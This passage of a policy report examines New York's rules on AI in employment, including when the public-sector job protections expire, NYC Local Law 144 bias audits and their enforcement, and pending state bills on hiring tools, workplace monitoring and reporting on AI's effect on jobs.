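| Civil Service Law section 80(10) | Jobs in state agencies, local governments and school districts | Yes, under the first amendment |
| Education Law sections 2510, 2585, 2588 and 3013 | Jobs in school districts and some regional education bodies | Yes, under the expansion as amended in 2026 |
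| Education Law section 6306(12) | Jobs in community colleges | Published law marks it as expiring, but the amendment gives no explicit date |
| Education Law sections 355-a(14), 6206(24) and 1950(20) | Jobs at SUNY, CUNY and regional education boards | Probably, but the amendment gives no explicit date |
| State Technology Law section 402-a | Local governments' and universities' lists of employment tools | Published law marks it as expiring, but the amendment gives no explicit date |
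| State Technology Law section 402 | State agencies' lists of employment tools | No |

The uncertainty comes from the closing sections of the 2026 amendment. One section makes the 2025 expansion expire on July 1, 2028. Another, in the New York State Senate's text, makes the amendment's own provisions take effect "on the same date and in the same manner as" the expansion, but the amendment does not directly give those provisions an end date.

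The editors of the published law appear to have read "in the same manner" as carrying over the expiry date. The New York State Senate's online copy marks section 402-a as repealed on July 1, 2028. FindLaw (2026), a commercial legal publisher, gives the same date for the community college provision and attributes it to the expansion's closing section. The same reasoning would apply to SUNY, CUNY and the regional boards, because the same amendment added their provisions.

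An editor's note is not law, however. In 2028 a union could argue that the phrase concerns only how the provisions begin, so the university protections are permanent. The better reading is probably that they expire, since the Legislature had little reason to protect professors permanently while letting schoolteachers' protection lapse, and the New York State Senate's *Continuation in office of boards, bureaus, teachers, principals and other employees* (2026) marks a matching provision for city school districts as expiring that day. The Legislature could remove the doubt by renewing the protections or stating the expiration date explicitly.

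State agencies' duty to publish lists of their automated employment tools does not have this problem. Only the heading of that provision changes in 2028, according to the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* (2026).

### The unions' case and the Manhattan Institute's objection

The unions defend the protections as a way to preserve both job security and the quality of public services. CSEA's *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025) supported the expansion because it would protect local employees from layoffs and cuts in hours or salary and require employers to report their use of AI. The Professional Staff Congress, which represents CUNY faculty and staff, worked with New York State United Teachers to draft the amendments, according to the Manhattan Institute.

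New York State United Teachers (2025), the teachers' union, made the argument about services most fully. It wrote that governments often use AI to decide eligibility for benefits without oversight or the knowledge of the people affected. It argued that human judgment should come before automation when a public employee's decision could change someone's life. The union also wrote, incorrectly, that the February 2025 amendment had required human review, when the amendment had in fact repealed that requirement.

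The mistake matters because the ban on transferring duties is the closest thing the statute still has to a human review rule. If caseworkers decide who receives a benefit today, an agency cannot transfer that decision to an AI system. But the ban protects the caseworker's duty and does not give applicants a right to have a person decide. It also does not protect applicants to a new program that uses AI from the beginning, or anyone turned away by a fixed formula.

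The Manhattan Institute objects that the ban blocks the changes that make AI valuable. Agencies save the most when software takes over routine work such as processing, sorting and drafting, and the ban applies to that work even if every employee keeps the same job and pay. The think tank adds that agencies will avoid useful projects because the law does not define its key terms. It also sees a political imbalance, because public employees gain a lot from the protections and are organized to defend them, while the losses are spread thinly among millions of residents.

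The Manhattan Institute offers substantial evidence that AI can save time. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average, and a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. However, the workers in both cases used AI to help with their own jobs, so the results are better evidence for AI assistance, which New York's law may well allow, than for handing whole tasks to AI.

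A better example for the objection comes from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, who estimate that 84% of the British central government's complex but repetitive transactions are highly automatable. New York's ban could prevent an agency from using AI to automate such work even as employees retire, depending on what "currently performed" means. The Manhattan Institute does not name a project that an agency has dropped because of the law, so the extent of the harm remains a prediction.

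### The Nassau County dispute

The closest thing to a test case is a charge that the Civil Service Employees Association filed with the Public Employment Relations Board in September 2025 against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office. The union alleged that the office, without negotiating, had used automated systems to enter case information, which union members had previously done, and had reduced their overtime opportunities. It held a "Rally Against the Bot" the following month. The state's job protections did not yet cover county employees, so the union relied on collective-bargaining law and its contract.

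The Manhattan Institute, which recounts the dispute, argues that a similar charge could now also rest on the statute. That is true in principle, but the statute's examples of partial displacement are cuts in "non-overtime" hours, wages and benefits, so lost overtime might not count unless the union could show that the lost pay was a cut in wages. The union would have a better claim under the ban on transferring duties, but it would first have to show that the software was an AI system capable of directly affecting the public. A program that only copied case details from one database to another would probably be basic automation. Bargaining law might therefore remain the more useful protection for this kind of work.

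The Manhattan Institute searched court decisions, PERB decisions and public administrative records and found no formal dispute under the act itself. Charges filed with PERB generally become public only after a decision, often a year or more after filing, so a charge that city or county workers filed in early 2026 might not be public until 2027.

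## Private employers: the city's bias audit for hiring tools and the later state bills

The state's limits on replacing workers with AI protect only government workers. A private company in New York can give an employee's work to software and use software to choose whom to hire or promote. New York City regulates the use of software in hiring and promotion through Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires a yearly bias audit. While the city was writing the detailed rules, the research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, described the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems.

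The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes and enforces the rules. It held two rounds of public comment and delayed enforcement twice, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of how employers responded to the law. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

### Which tools count

The law applies to automated employment decision tools, or AEDTs. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes these as computational processes based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in employment. To qualify, a tool must produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation. The law covers screening for jobs and promotions, but not decisions about pay, schedules or dismissal.

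Most disputes over coverage turn on the words "substantially assist." DCWP's rules limit the whole phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies only on the tool's output;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

A company might combine a software score with an interview and a reference check. If the score counts for 40%, the interview for 35% and the references for 25%, the software is an AEDT because its score has the greatest weight. If the company lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the references' weight to 35%, the law no longer applies, although the score can still decide the outcome for many applicants. But if the company uses the score to reject the bottom half of applicants before anyone reads their files, it relies on the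 score alone at that stage and needs an audit.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers apply this test themselves. They do not have to register their tools or explain to the city why they consider a tool exempt. Few employers record exactly how much weight they give a recruiter's judgment, so a company can often say in good faith that its staff make the decision and the software is only one consideration.

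The state requires government employers to list employment tools that "materially" automate or replace human decisions. This test could be broader in practice than the city's, even though it omits "assist" and so seems narrower, because the state has no rule that a tool must outweigh every other factor. A score that counts for 30% of a decision might materially automate part of it, and the government employer has to judge whether it does.

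Misjudging whether software is covered has more serious consequences for a private employer than for a public agency. An agency that decides its software is covered adds an entry to a list, while an employer must pay an auditor and publish figures that a rejected applicant might use in a discrimination suit. The city's law therefore gives companies a reason to read the definition narrowly.

### How the audit measures bias

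An employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not be employed by the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The audit compares results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women and white men, but does not cover age or disability.

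The central figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most often selected group. For example, an employer uses a tool to choose which of 500 applicants to interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 50 | 50 / 200 = 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
| Men | 300 | 120 | 120 / 300 = 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.40 = 1 |

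The tool selects women at 62.5% of the rate it selects men. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. If 80 of the 200 women and 170 of the 300 men score above the median, the rates are 0.40 and about 0.57, and the women's impact ratio is about 0.71.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to meet a minimum ratio or to act on a bad result. Under the "four-fifths rule," federal guidelines on employee selection have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a general sign of adverse impact. The tool in the first example, with a ratio of 0.625, would have to select 64 women instead of 50 to reach that level, but a company can publish that ratio and keep using the tool. The state's 2024 act would have required a state agency to stop using a system it found to be biased.

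Other discrimination laws still apply, and a low ratio might help an applicant show that a tool had an unlawful effect. But it does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications relevant to the job. The audit also does not test whether the chosen applicants do the job well, and even a program that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample.

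The data can also weaken the audit. The rules let several employers who use the same tool rely on one audit of their combined data, so a company's published ratios may mostly describe other companies' applicants. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for very small groups are unreliable, but without them the audit may omit some of the people most likely to be missing from a tool's training data.

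### Publication, notice and penalties

The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, including the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation.

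A candidate can ask for an alternative process, but the rules do not require the employer to offer one. DLA Piper therefore overstates the provision when it describes it as a right to "opt out." Disability law may separately require an accommodation.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day that an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate. The fines could become large for a company that screens thousands of people, but only if DCWP finds out about the violations.

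### What the state's auditors found

The first evidence of low compliance came from outside government. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper, examined 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. The paper could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no posted audit may not use a covered tool or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool.

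In December 2025 State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 "ineffective." DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public postings, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells audit services and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

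DCWP had not confirmed the 17 potential violations. But the sample probably made compliance look better than it was. DCWP took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits, so the sample could not have included companies that committed the more serious violation of using a covered tool and posting nothing.

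DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such companies, and it received two in two years, according to a company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The auditors tested the complaint process by making 12 calls to 311, the city's information line. Operators routed only three of the calls correctly. They often sent callers to the wrong agency, and told one to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

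Candidates usually learn about an AEDT from the employer's notice, so even with better call handling, they would be less likely to complain about an employer that sends no notice. Two complaints are therefore weak evidence of how many employers comply.

DCWP also did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it judged possible violations, although the two agencies had an arrangement for technical advice.

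The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. It fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to clarify how to file a complaint, train its staff, track complaints until they are resolved, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has reported, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. The accepted changes should improve how the department handles the cases it receives but do little to increase their number.

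### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become more aggressive. Its commissioner since early 2026, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine represented the administration at the Council's AI hearing in October, and that its strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

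Local Law 144 is one of those existing laws, but it has not been the department's most visible priority. WilmerHale describes an early focus on pricing, subscription cancellation, algorithmic decisions and worker protections, and the pending rules it lists concern hidden fees and AI chatbots. The 2023 rules on hiring tools, including the three-part test, remain in place. Stricter enforcement would catch employers that ignore the law, but not those that keep their software's weight in hiring decisions just below the level at which the rules apply.

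A bill before the Council, which Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026, might bring in more complaints. It would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online complaints portal, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). The portal would take complaints about AI that violates "consumer protection laws," but the summary does not specify whether that includes Local Law 144.

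### State bills on hiring and monitoring

State legislators have proposed several laws for private employers. Some would keep the city's independent audit, while others would rely on self-assessment, lawsuits, limits on use or reports about jobs:

| Bill | Main duty | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4394-A | Yearly self-assessment of hiring tools | Attorney general; no new right to sue | In the Senate Labor Committee since December 2025 |
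| New York AI Act (S1169) | Independent audits of high-risk AI and a ban on algorithmic discrimination | Attorney general and private lawsuits | Introduced in January 2025 |
| BOSS Act (S10290) | Independent assessment of employment tools and limits on monitoring | Labor commissioner; includes a section on civil liability | Introduced in May 2026 |
| AI Labor Information Act (S8706-B/A9581-B) | Yearly report on AI and jobs | Labor Department fines | Passed both houses in June 2026 |

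New York State Senate's *S. 4394--A* (2025) is the bill most likely to weaken the city's law. It covers a tool only if the maker developed and marketed it, or someone modified it, to be the "controlling factor" in a decision to hire, promote or dismiss. A controlling factor has more weight than all the others combined. The city's law covers the software score worth 40% in the earlier example, but the bill would not. A vendor that sells its product as an aid to recruiters could also argue that the product is exempt.

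Employers and developers would assess their own tools each year. They would have to describe the foreseeable risks of unlawful discrimination, their safeguards, and how they had tested or would test the tool's validity, which the city's audit does not cover. But they would not have to calculate impact ratios, hire an outside auditor or publish the assessment. The attorney general could request the assessment, and would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before starting an enforcement action.

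The bill's section 757 would treat a company that meets these requirements as complying with any local rule on audits of such tools. This would have an odd result in the city, where the stricter test would apply to the less influential tool. An employer whose software decides more than half of the outcome could replace the independent audit with a self-assessment, while one whose software counts for 40% would fall outside the state bill and still need the city's audit. Both employers would probably still have to give candidates the city's notice, because section 757 mentions audits, assessments and governance programs but not notices.

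The Senate amended the bill into this form on December 5, 2025 and returned it to the Labor Committee, according to Open States' *S 4394* (2025). The Assembly version is closer to the city's model. New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A3914* defines an impartial "disparate impact analysis" that tests whether a tool is likely to harm any group protected by state discrimination law. This would add characteristics such as age and disability to those the city's audit covers.

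The New York AI Act, sponsored by Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would cover high-risk uses of AI beyond employment. It would require independent audits, as Local Law 144 does, but would also let people harmed by algorithmic discrimination sue. Under Local Law 144, an employer's main risk is a fine for a missing audit or notice.

Gonzalez's BOSS Act, the New York State Senate's *Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act* (2026), also builds on the city's model. It covers tools used "to assist or replace" human decisions, without the word "substantially," so a company could not avoid the law by giving its software less weight. Its definition of an employment decision includes pay, schedules, discipline, dismissal and work assignments. An auditor would need to have been independent of the tool's developers and users for five years. The bill would also apply to state and local governments as employers.

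The bill would limit electronic monitoring of workers, which Local Law 144 does not do. An employer could monitor workers electronically only for listed purposes, such as safety or quality control, and only by the least invasive means that could reasonably achieve them. It could not use tools with facial or emotion recognition, or record audio or video of a workplace in an employee's home. It also could not rely primarily on monitoring data to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss anyone, or to set pay. A person would have to check the data, consider other information and exercise independent judgment. This would give private workers a form of the human review that the Legislature removed from the LOADinG Act.

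Similar proposals have made slow progress. Bloomberg Law's *AI and 'Bossware' Targeted by NY Workplace Restrictions Bill* described an earlier version with fines of up to $1,500 per offense. An Assembly bill would require an impact assessment within the year before a tool's use, much like the city's audit. It reached the Rules Committee in June 2025, according to Open States' *Relates to restricting the use of electronic monitoring* (2025). Bills that do not pass by the end of 2026 lapse with the two-year session.

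Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) traces Connecticut's new rules on hiring tools to laws such as Local Law 144. The rules, which take effect in October 2027, will require notices to applicants and employees but not a bias audit, the city law's central requirement. A court may still consider an employer's own testing in a discrimination case.

### Reporting the effect of AI on jobs

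The AI Labor Information Act is the only state bill in the table that has passed both houses. The Senate gave it final passage on June 4, 2026, after the Assembly approved it earlier that week, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). It would collect information about how AI is affecting employment, but it would not require an audit or restrict any use of AI.

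The act would apply to businesses in New York that employ more than 50 people or are publicly traded. By March 1 each year, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026), they would have to give the state Labor Department estimates for the previous year of:

- employees displaced by AI;
- employees whose hours fell because of AI;
- employees hired, or given more hours, because of AI;
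- vacant positions left unfilled because of AI.

The last figure could be especially useful, because a company can shrink its workforce through AI without laying anyone off. Businesses would also report why and how often they use AI, how people oversee it, and whether it handles sensitive personal data. The department would publish yearly totals by industry, location and business size. A company that failed to report could face a fine of up to $500 a day, but the department could waive or reduce it if the company filed within 90 days of a notice, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*.

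The main weakness is that companies would have to decide for themselves which job changes AI had caused. A firm that cuts staff after weak sales and a new software purchase could reasonably attribute the cuts to either. A critic quoted by the National Law Review suggested that the state work with AI companies to get more timely information about AI use. That information might show which tasks businesses give to AI, but not whether they cut jobs as a result, so it could only supplement employers' reports.

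Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing advance notice of large layoffs under the state's WARN Act whether automation contributed to the layoffs. Legislators have also proposed amending the act to address AI. These notices come sooner than yearly reports but don't cover small job cuts or unfilled vacancies. The proposed Workforce Stabilization Act would require some businesses to assess AI's effects before introducing it and would place a surcharge on certain corporations that use AI or displace workers with it.

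Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on the AI Labor Information Act by September 4, 2026, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that its sponsors were urging her to sign it. By November 23 she had acted on a batch of 61 other bills, vetoing 21. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reported that she had negotiated chapter amendments for at least five of the bills she signed, so she could also sign the labor act on condition that the Legislature narrow it in 2027.

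One of the bills Hochul vetoed in November would have required generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers. She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and to possible free-speech problems (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The free-speech objection concerned artistic and expressive content, so it is barely relevant to workforce reports to a state agency. Her objection to uniform rules could matter more, because a 51-person firm and a multinational bank would have to answer the same questions under the labor act.
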